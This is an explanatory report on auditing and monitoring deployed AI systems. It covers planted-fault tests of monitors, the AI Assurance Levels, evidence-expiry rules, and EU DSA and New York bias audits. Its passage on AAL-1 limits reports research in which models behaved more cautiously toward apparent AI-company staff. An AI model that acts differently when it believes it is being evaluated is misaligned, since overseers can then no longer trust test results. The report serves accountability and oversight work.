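| Planted fault | What should catch it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about savings, added to the queue that the agency's experts grade | The graders, then the error-rate alarm | Accuracy |
| Dangerous replies, sent through a copy of the output filter | The filter, then the staff who review its flags | Severe harm |
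| A shortened system prompt on a spare server that the public can't reach | The check that compares settings with the approved ones | Approved version |

Where a fault is added matters because it tests only the steps after that point. Wrong answers added to the grading queue test the graders and the alarm, but not whether the log would have captured those answers.

The number of faults, n, follows from the same zero-failure formula as the smallest audit sample. Monitoring that catches only 95% of faults should have at most a 5% chance of catching all n:

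0.95ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

Rounding up gives 59. If the monitoring catches all 59 planted faults, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such faults. One miss lowers the detection rate the auditor can claim to about 92%, and allowing one miss while still claiming 95% requires 93 faults. Even good monitoring can fail the test, since a system with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59.

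The claim covers only faults like those planted. The auditor should list possible faults and choose from the list at random, since 59 versions of the same outdated savings limit are closer to one test than to 59. A mixed set supports a weaker claim about each kind of fault than about the mix as a whole. If 20 of the faults are disabled filters and the monitoring catches all 20, the auditor can claim only that it detects at least 86% of disabled filters. Planting more faults from the list would not show how the monitoring handles a fault missing from the list.

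The agency's sequential test needs about eight days to detect a doubling of the error rate, so it would usually miss a doubling that lasted two days. The auditor and the agency should therefore agree beforehand how large a fault the alarm has to catch, and how soon. Running 59 eight-day tests one after another would take over 15 months. The auditor can instead add errors to old graded answers and run them through the alarm software in an afternoon, and save the live tests for finding out how people respond.

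The auditor also has to count alarms during periods with no fault, because an alarm that goes off every day would catch every planted fault. False alarms waste time, and staff who receive too many stop reacting, which Naveed and colleagues list among the common problems of monitoring. With the original Epic model, clinicians had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

For the live tests, the auditor should record when the fault began, when the alarm went off, when somebody looked at it and when somebody fixed the fault. If all 59 alarms go off but staff act on only 50, the software has passed but the agency has responded to only 85% of the faults. Staff response often gets the least attention. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. Nirujan and colleagues found that few of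 the designs they reviewed connected warning signals to a person responsible for acting on them.

The staff on duty shouldn't know about the test in advance, or they will be unusually alert. At least one manager should know, so that somebody can stop the test and keep staff from searching for a fault that doesn't exist. If there are too many planted faults, staff might dismiss a real alarm as another test.

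Real faults can provide the same kind of evidence if the operator keeps a record of them. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff noticed from a weekly email and control charts that two of the algorithms had dropped to zero runs a week. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. Staff ran it by hand on request until they had corrected the routing rules. In the other, a change to the technical systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic retired it because a replacement was already in use.

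Both incidents show that people at the clinic read the warnings and acted on them. But a drop in the weekly count to zero is about the easiest fault to spot. If an algorithm had run as often as usual but measured the wrong part of the image, the count would not have changed. The clinic relies on the people who review the algorithm's output to report errors of that kind.

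## What do the AI Assurance Levels add, and how long does a conclusion hold?

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are four grades that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 for confidence in an audit of a company that develops frontier AI. For each level, the proposal describes the access and time an auditor needs and what readers still have to take on trust, most importantly that the company isn't deceiving the auditor. Higher levels make a conclusion more trustworthy when the auditor reaches it, but don't stop it from going out of date. Although a finding about March remains true in June, it becomes weaker evidence about the system in service each time the operator changes something.

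### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best available. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Limited | Moderate | High | Very high |
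| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Questions and answers for several versions, with filters on or off | Some internal values, and samples of logs | Every model's internals, and the training data | Also tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure |
| Access to the organisation | Selected documents and key staff | Safety documents, decision records and staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision | Full access for several separate teams, with short-notice inspections |
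| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Expected readiness | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, tries to provoke failures, and reads what the company provides. These checks can reveal capabilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safety measures, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They can't show whether staff do what the documents describe, or whether the company has systems it didn't mention. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

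At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats some of the company's evaluations, asks staff how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the audited models are the ones in service. These checks can detect sloppy safety work and cherry-picked results. The auditor might conclude that the company's capability tests were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. Readers still have to assume that the parts the auditor didn't sample resemble the parts it did, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor.

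An AAL-3 auditor stays for years, monitors the systems automatically and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. This should uncover most concealment. For example, the auditor could account for the company's computing power and conclude that it hid no training run above an agreed size. Readers have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

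At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company might cheat. The methods include hardware attestation, rewards for whistleblowers, and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. The auditor could then confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them. The remaining risks are entirely new ways of cheating and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

### Abstraction errors

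Each level is meant to rule out more "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but wrong to treat it as representative of the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four, and each could affect the hypothetical benefits agency too:

- Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. The agency's auditor might test the website assistant while the telephone service runs an older model.
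- Configuration drift becomes an abstraction error if, for example, someone relaxes a filter and the auditor still treats the tested settings as the ones in service.
- Non-compositional safety means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A filter that checks one message at a time could miss a dangerous question that a claimant spreads over three messages.
- Boundary mismatch means that a company protects its public product well but leaves something more valuable exposed, such as the model's weights. The agency might secure its website while dozens of staff share a password to the database of benefit rules.

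An AAL-1 auditor can rule out only some of these errors, such as mistaking a test of the model for a test of the whole system. At AAL-2, the auditor checks which models are in service, which rules out some configuration drift. Portfolio blindness is much harder to rule out, because the auditor needs to know about every system the company runs. This is why the higher levels require access to the whole organisation and an account of its computing power.

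### How the levels compare with the accountants' terms

ISAE 3000 lets the practitioner decide how to reach a given level of assurance, while the AALs specify the access and typical methods. This makes the AALs easier to check, since an outsider can ask whether the auditor had access to the logs. But an auditor could have all the access AAL-2 requires and still do poor work.

The term "limited assurance" can mislead because accountants use it too, but an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An accountant who did this would probably struggle to gather enough evidence even for a limited assurance report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements wouldn't qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. "Moderate" is also confusing, because the PCAOB's older interpretation uses it for the risk that remains after a limited assurance engagement.

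Reasonable assurance doesn't correspond exactly to any of the four levels, but it probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Under ISAE 3000, misstatements can be intentional, so an accountant can't assume that the client is honest the way an AAL-2 auditor does. But reasonable assurance doesn't require years of continuous access.

AAL-4 has no equivalent in accounting. Brundage and colleagues found no good definition of "very high assurance" in the auditing literature and borrowed the idea from arms-control verification, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. They think AAL-4 audits might eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

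An AI Assurance Level describes only how far readers can trust the audit, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a different four-step scale, which rates the AI system itself. The lowest rating means that the assessors had too little access, and the next, a "2", means that the system fell below basic industry expectations. AAL-2 implies no such criticism of the system.

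### Applying the levels to one threshold

The AALs grade confidence in conclusions about an AI developer's risks as a whole. An AAL-3 audit of the agency's vendor would therefore be no evidence that at most 1% of the assistant's answers were wrong in March. But the agency's auditor could borrow the idea of listing assumptions. One possible translation for the accuracy limit is:

| Comparable level | What the auditor does | What readers still have to assume |
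|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Asks the assistant several hundred new questions and reads the agency's own reports | The questions resemble real ones, and the agency's reports are true |
| AAL-2 | Grades a random sample of March's answers and checks the log against the vendor's bills | The agency isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Collects the log directly throughout the year and can examine anything | The collection tools work, and at least one auditor is honest |
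| AAL-4 | Adds attested servers, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

A larger sample doesn't remove the need for assumptions about honesty. An auditor who grades 1,693 answers from a log that the agency has secretly edited gets a precise estimate for the wrong population. Even a perfectly secure log doesn't help much if the auditor grades only 45 answers from it. A report on the accuracy limit needs to give both the statistical confidence and the assumptions about honesty.

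### Which forecasts have come true

The AAL-1 forecast was unlikely to be wrong, because Brundage and colleagues already counted an outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The AAL-2 forecast was for early to mid-2026, provided companies invested in protecting their secrets during audits and auditors standardised their methods.

The condition on methods doesn't seem to have been met. In August 2026, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. In September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. There is a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1. An AAL-2 auditor needs to interview the people who built the system, but according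 to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), AEF-1 doesn't require access to them, the development process or the code.

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 haven't arrived. The closest thing to AAL-3 is a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026. He wants outside evaluators to work inside frontier AI companies. He said that at Anthropic they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings.

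So far, the levels seem to have influenced researchers more than auditors. No published audit report appears to carry an AAL label, although a company could have commissioned one privately. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses the levels as a reference point and calls their scope the most expansive in the literature. It adds that nobody had proposed auditing whether a company's staff understand their own systems.

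Demand for audits is growing anyway. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* credits three US states with preparing the way for audits of frontier models. The White House and several large AI companies released an accord on 29 September that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires.

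### How a conclusion ages

An auditor's conclusion can concern a moment, a past period or the present. If the auditor confirms only that the agency's approved version was running at noon on 31 March, the agency could have run something else at 11:00. A conclusion that the approved version ran throughout March would rule that out, but it wouldn't cover 1 April. To draw a conclusion about the present, the auditor has to keep collecting evidence and revise the conclusion when the evidence changes.

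Monitoring alone doesn't establish whether an earlier conclusion still holds. Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that assurance also involves judging whether the system is still acceptable to run. The agency can check its error rate every hour and see it rise from 0.7% to 0.9% without anyone independent deciding what that means for last month's clean report.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expect conclusions about logging and access controls to last longer, and those about who makes decisions to last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year could release about three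 between audits.

Brundage and colleagues want audits timed to match these speeds. An auditor would examine governance once or twice a year, review new models and incidents as they occur, and monitor settings and drift continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change to any of them would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate.

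The agency needs both an expiry date and a list of events that void a conclusion. A listed event, such as a new model version, can end reliance on the conclusion the same day, but only if somebody notices and reports it. An expiry date works even if nobody notices a change, though it may leave an outdated conclusion in force for months. Deciding which changes are material is harder, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on this for AI.

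### Expiry and voiding events in R-BED

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes detailed rules for deciding when evidence about an AI system stops being valid. Each piece of evidence gets a record that states which claim it supports, which configuration the assessor tested, when somebody must review it and, optionally, when it expires. The record also lists the components the evidence depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When somebody changes a component, the effect depends on that rating and the size of the change:

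- "No effect" means that staff only record the change.
- "Review" means that a person confirms whether the evidence still holds.
- "Retest" means that nobody can use the evidence for new decisions until the test has been repeated. It can support an existing permission to operate until a set deadline.
- "Invalid" means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, which then counts as unresolved.

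The aim is to avoid repeating every test after every change. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, an AI agent that issues refunds has four pieces of supporting evidence. A major model update would invalidate one, require retesting another and reviewing a third, and leave the fourth unaffected.

If a record lists no dependencies, any change above the smallest size triggers a retest, so an operator can't keep its evidence valid by leaving the list empty. Permission to operate can't outlast the evidence it depends on. By default, it lasts at most 90 days for the systems that need the closest monitoring, and 180 or 365 days for less worrying systems. Incidents, failed drills and crossed thresholds can also trigger a reassessment before permission expires.

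Srivastava calls all these cadences and thresholds illustrative and says that nobody has validated the method empirically. The rules also don't account for how small changes add up. The agency could rewrite most of its system prompt in 20 small edits, possibly without triggering a retest. An organisation that adopts R-BED has to set its own limit on cumulative change.

### A filter change two weeks after a clean report

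Suppose the agency's auditor reports on 10 April that the assistant stayed within all three limits in March. On 24 April the agency loosens its medical filter because the filter has been sending too many harmless questions to human advisers. The assistant now answers about 4,000 more medical questions a month. The March report is still correct, but the public will read it as describing the current service.

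The accuracy evidence holds up fairly well. Suppose the March sample showed that at most 0.8% of answers, or 8,000 in a million, were wrong. If nothing else changes, the assistant will give 1,004,000 answers in May, and the 1% limit will allow 10,040 wrong ones. The agency would break the limit only if more than 2,040 of the 4,000 new answers, or about half, were wrong. The auditor could check this by grading a few dozen of the new answers.

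The severe-harm evidence does not show that the assistant would stay within the agency's limit of ten dangerous answers a month. In the earlier replay example, 0.2% of its answers to questions mentioning medicines were dangerous, or about four a month from 2,000 questions. At the same rate, the 4,000 new answers would add eight, for a total of about 12. The true number could be higher, because the filter may have been holding back the riskiest questions.

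The agency has broken the approved-version rule if nobody approved the new setting before it went live. Even if somebody did, the auditor's evidence covers only the old configuration.

R-BED's default rules give similar answers if the change counts as minor. The ratings in the second column are assumptions about the agency.

| Evidence in the April report | Dependence on the filter | Smallest change ("patch") | Minor change | Major change |
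|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous advice | Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Graded sample for accuracy | Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Checks on which model was running | Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

The agency might have changed only one number in a settings file, so its staff could call the change a patch and avoid the retest. Somebody outside the team that made the change should classify it by how much it affects the system's answers rather than how much code changed.

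The severe-harm conclusion would carry a warning from 24 April under the automatic downgrading that Brundage and colleagues propose. An ordinary assurance report has no such mechanism. ISAE 3000 does not require the auditor to carry out further procedures after the date of the report, so the agency could leave the report on its website all year without anyone outside learning about the filter.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

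A company that makes a little over three major releases a year and commissions an AAL-1 audit for each would spend about $1 million to $2 million annually, based on the proposed cost range. Desai warns that an overly expensive process would exclude smaller developers. The proponents reply that the assurance level should match the risk, and that automation and shared infrastructure could reduce costs. They accept that the savings may disappear if more dangerous systems need more intensive testing.

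Experts may be scarcer than money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialist subcontractors and training academics as auditors. This seems realistic for testing models, but few academics have run the kind of training and security operations that an AAL-3 auditor would have to examine.

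An audit of one threshold can take much less work. For the agency, grading 1,693 answers takes about 280 hours, and after the filter change the agency needs to repeat only the tests that the change affects.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues largely agree about the problem. At AAL-3, they require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. But their independence rules are lightest at AAL-1, the only level they considered achievable when they wrote.

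Closer access can make it harder for auditors to stay independent. Chiodo expects auditors who work in a company's office to befriend the staff and become reluctant to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues see embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company continuously, and note that US regulators already use them at major financial institutions and nuclear plants. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would check the company, which should reduce the damage if one team became too friendly with the staff.

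The proponents and evaluators have ties of their own. Brundage founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes frontier AI audits. Fortune (2026) reported that its funders included the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage replies in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI isn't trying to become the auditor, though it plans pilot audits. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement.

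### Labels that promise too much

The words "audit" and "assurance" can suggest more rigorous work than was done. Over 66% of the audits reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* were concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role. The review concludes that such audits are closer to evaluations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

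AAL-1 is the most vulnerable to this objection. Its methods can miss deliberate concealment by the company, and perhaps changes in the model's behaviour. Krywko describes research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce in which models adapted to who the user seemed to be, and responded more cautiously to apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses a recognisable account could get a slightly flattering result.

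Brundage and colleagues defend AAL-1 as a starting point that provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They also want every report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level and reasoning. As with limited assurance reports, this mainly helps people who read the full report, because a company can still advertise "AAL-1" without repeating what its auditor took on trust.

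## What have assurance engagements on deployed AI systems delivered so far?

Most published engagements have checked whether a company has the policies, settings and documents that a law or standard requires. They have found failures, such as late replies to people who report illegal content. But none of the prominent engagements lets a reader confirm that an AI system stayed within a numerical error limit while in service. Most of the evidence comes from the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest online platforms and search engines.

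### What the Digital Services Act requires

The audits cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors must examine recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos each user sees, and moderation systems, which find and restrict prohibited content. The rules now also apply to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first audited period starts four months after a service is notified of its designation, and the report is due within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first report should be ready by about December 2027.

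The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. It requires auditors to give reasonable rather than limited assurance, and defines reasonable assurance as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" that lets them assert whether the company complies. Audit risk is the risk of an incorrect opinion or conclusion about compliance. This is broader than engagement risk in ISAE 3000, because it also includes wrongly finding that a company did not comply.

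For each obligation, the auditor has to test the company's internal controls and analyse whether the company complied. Direct tests of an algorithm are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The regulation suggests reproducing the company's accuracy figures, testing in a simulated environment, collecting data from the live service and trying to provoke failures.

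The auditor must justify each sample's size and how it was chosen. The sample must represent the whole period and account for personalisation, groups such as minors, and changes to the service. For example, if a video platform shows teenagers and adults different feeds, the auditor should sample both groups or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. But the regulation sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate.

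| Conclusion on one obligation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor questions its benchmarks or recommends improvements |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

An auditor who can't reach any of these with reasonable assurance has to explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### The results of three rounds

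KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG is itself one of the auditors.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a fully positive overall opinion | 0 | 1 |
| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative, on recommender systems | 13–25%, depending on the obligation | 0% |
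| Negative, on telling people what happened to content they reported | 15% | 43% |

The percentages for individual obligations seem to exclude cases in which auditors couldn't reach a conclusion, since they add up to 100% without them. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, Stripchat's was positive, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

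In its response to the audits, Google (2025) objected that its services received negative overall opinions despite complying with 94% of the audited obligations. It added that a negative conclusion may concern an isolated event or the way a company documents its compliance. This is a fair criticism of the overall opinion, and readers learn much more from the separate conclusions. Under the same rule, one hour on unapproved settings would make the hypothetical benefits agency's overall opinion negative, even if every answer had been right.

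Companies are still publishing the 2026 reports. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected Pornhub's reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor chosen by the company can therefore still find against it.

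Scott and Jahangir also caution that the documents don't show whether companies are keeping users safe. In its 2026 risk assessment, which the company wrote rather than the auditor, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. It was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated content on the platform. Without the number of videos TikTok missed, nobody can calculate how often its labelling fails.

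### How auditors checked recommender systems

The DSA requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems work and, if they offer several versions, to let users choose between them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how the first audits of four platforms tested that choice. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) adds a later example.

| Service | Auditor | What the auditor did | Result |
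|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2024 | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Positive |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2024 | EY | Checked that users could find and change the option | Positive |
| TikTok, 2024 | KPMG | Couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes to the system during the period | Negative |
| X, 2025 | BDO | Asked staff, read the public documentation, and checked for the "For You" and "Following" tabs | Positive |

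EY's check on YouTube is the most informative of these because it examined what the system produced, but EY gave no figure for how much the options changed the recommendations. The checks on Facebook, Instagram and X confirmed that a control exists on the screen, which is roughly like confirming that the agency's medical filter has an on switch.

TikTok's auditor was the only one of the four to raise the problem of change over time, and the only one to give a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues see a wider pattern in which auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions while unsupported claims passed. Four reports are too few to establish such a pattern, but it would create a bad incentive. In 2025, BDO reported no notable changes to the audited systems on X over ten months, which is hard to believe of a social network's recommender system.

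The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, so auditors also had to consider whether platforms can identify minors. Identifying them depends partly on a classifier with a measurable error rate. EY reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but it published neither the accuracy nor the method. For Meta's platforms, EY accepted the age that users had stated, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would be treated as an adult and not counted as an error.

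Outside researchers have sometimes measured what the auditors didn't. Solarova and colleagues cite an experiment on the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only that explanations appeared would have missed the error. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to create simulated users, vary their age or behaviour, and record how the system responds.

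### Samples and error rates in the reports

The published reports give few details about samples. The appendix on test procedures and sampling methodology in BDO's report gives no sample size. To check the rule that advertisements must carry a label, BDO inspected "a sample of advertisements" and concluded that X complied. Some details are blacked out in the public version, so the Commission may know more than other readers.

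BDO also applied no materiality threshold to that rule, so, read literally, a single unlabelled advertisement would break it. No sample could rule out one such advertisement, and without knowing the sample size, readers can't tell whether the failure rate was below 1% or below 10%.

Auditors sometimes test a single case. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives the example of EY's check that Facebook confirms receipt when somebody reports illegal content. EY described inspecting "a submission" and finding that Facebook had sent a confirmation. If that was the whole test, one success shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Accountants accept very small tests of automated processes because software that works today should work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. Solarova and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for systems that keep learning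 from new data.

BDO's risk ratings are also hard to interpret. An auditor would normally offset a high inherent risk with a low detection risk, but BDO rated detection risk as medium for every obligation with a high inherent risk, and as low for most of those with a low inherent risk. BDO may use "detection risk" differently, perhaps to mean how hard a problem is to detect. If "high" meant 100% and "medium" meant 50%, an obligation with high inherent risk and medium control and detection risk would have an audit risk of 25%. BDO surely means something lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the ratings.

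The DSA comes closest to assurance on an error rate in content moderation. The largest services must publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each EU language, and the auditor must assess whether published information is free from material error. An auditor could therefore regrade a random sample of removed posts and give reasonable assurance on the company's accuracy figure.

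Auditors often found the figures missing. In the 2025 round, the obligation that includes these indicators received three negative conclusions and seven that were positive with comments, according to KPMG. Even a correct figure wouldn't show that the service had kept within a limit, because the DSA doesn't set one. A company could report that 12% of its automated removals were mistakes and still comply with the duty to report. The accuracy of removals also doesn't measure how many illegal posts the system missed.

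### Where auditors declined to conclude

Auditors have often declined to give a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY did this for 14 provisions on Facebook, and KPMG for six on TikTok. They explained that an investigation might produce contrary evidence they hadn't seen.

Holznagel calls these gaps illegitimate. He argues that nothing in the DSA lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator is looking at it, and that an audit is especially useful in such cases. EY had stated that Facebook cooperated fully, so lack of access doesn't explain the gaps. When FTI audited X in 2024, it examined X's risk assessments despite an open investigation, which showed that the work was possible. FTI reported seeing no evidence that X had carried out the assessments robustly.

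X then replaced FTI with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) points out that FTI had broken with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. The change shows why critics worry about companies choosing their own auditors, though it doesn't prove that X wanted an easier audit.

BDO's report covered 75 requirements:

- It gave 51 a positive conclusion, with or without comments.
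- It declined to conclude on ten because of Commission proceedings.
- For the other 14, X had reported no relevant events, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its processes.

One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X reported no such case in ten months, which is remarkable for a network of its size. An auditor could have tested the claim by sampling removed posts and counting how many came from the same accounts.

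BDO issued a negative overall opinion because of the ten gaps, although it had not reached a negative conclusion on any obligation. EY had the same problem with Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. A "negative" opinion can therefore mean either that the auditor found a breach or that it couldn't tell whether there was one.

The ten gaps included the rules on X's public archive of advertisements. In December 2025, about three months after BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes this as the first fine under the DSA. BDO had left the archive rules out of its audit, so readers got no warning of the fine from it.

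### The dispute over criteria, scope and independence

The critics' most serious complaint is that companies help write the standard they are judged by. EY's 2025 audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) makes Google's management responsible for interpreting the law and developing benchmarks. BDO's report gives X the same role. Facebook, for example, decided that handling a complaint in a "timely" way meant within 72 hours. It also decided that a user posts illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance in which EY told Facebook that its reading of the law was wrong.

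The regulation partly supports the auditors. It requires them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks, and lets them add comments if they think a benchmark is poor. Holznagel objects that an auditor who simply accepts the company's definitions is checking compliance with the company's version of the law. His argument is convincing, but the benchmarks still have some value. Once Facebook has committed to 72 hours, an auditor can measure how often it takes longer, and outsiders can argue that 72 hours is too long.

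Official guidance can reduce this problem. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their measures with the guidelines. Operators of public chatbots have no comparable official benchmark for wrong answers.

In its report on Google Play, EY declines to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, explaining that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel sees that possibility as a reason to test them. EY says it examined algorithms only as far as it needed to judge compliance. That limit is reasonable when the obligation is to publish an explanation, but much less so when the company has to assess the risks its algorithms create.

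Later events have raised doubts about the narrow tests. EY had found that Facebook and Instagram users could easily choose a different feed. Campaigners complained that the choice didn't last, and Holznagel noted that the audits didn't mention this. In May 2026 the Irish media regulator opened investigations into whether the design of both platforms prevents people from exercising that choice (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator hasn't shown that Meta broke the law, but a test of user behaviour could have answered its question.

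The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which an auditor depends too much on its client, and mention rotating firms or publicly funded auditors as alternatives. The regulation restricts the other work an auditor can do for the same client and forbids the company from influencing the audit's methods. BDO confirmed that it had done no related consulting for X and that its fee didn't depend on the result. These rules deal with direct conflicts of interest, but not with an auditor's wish to be hired again next year.

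The Commission's regulation describes the audits as one source of information among several for regulators. BDO's report is public, but it is intended only for X and the authorities, and BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone else who relies on it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires something closer to a measured rate. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group:

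impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. The audit normally uses data from real hiring, so readers can see how the tool treated actual candidates. Employers without enough data of their own may use other employers' data or test data, which may not represent their own applicants.

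The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply, although other discrimination laws apply. A reader could compare the published ratio with a threshold of their choice, such as the 0.8 that US regulators have long used as a rule of thumb. But the ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because rejected candidates may not know that software was involved.

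### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

AI vendors often offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the vendor's controls over security and, optionally, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions.

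Suppose the benefits agency has a control under which experts grade 1,000 random answers each month and a manager reviews the result. A SOC 2 auditor could pick three months and confirm that the grading and the review took place. If the experts found an error rate of 1.4% in one of those months and the manager recorded a plan to reduce it, the control worked as designed. The auditor could then issue an entirely clean report even though the agency had exceeded its 1% limit.

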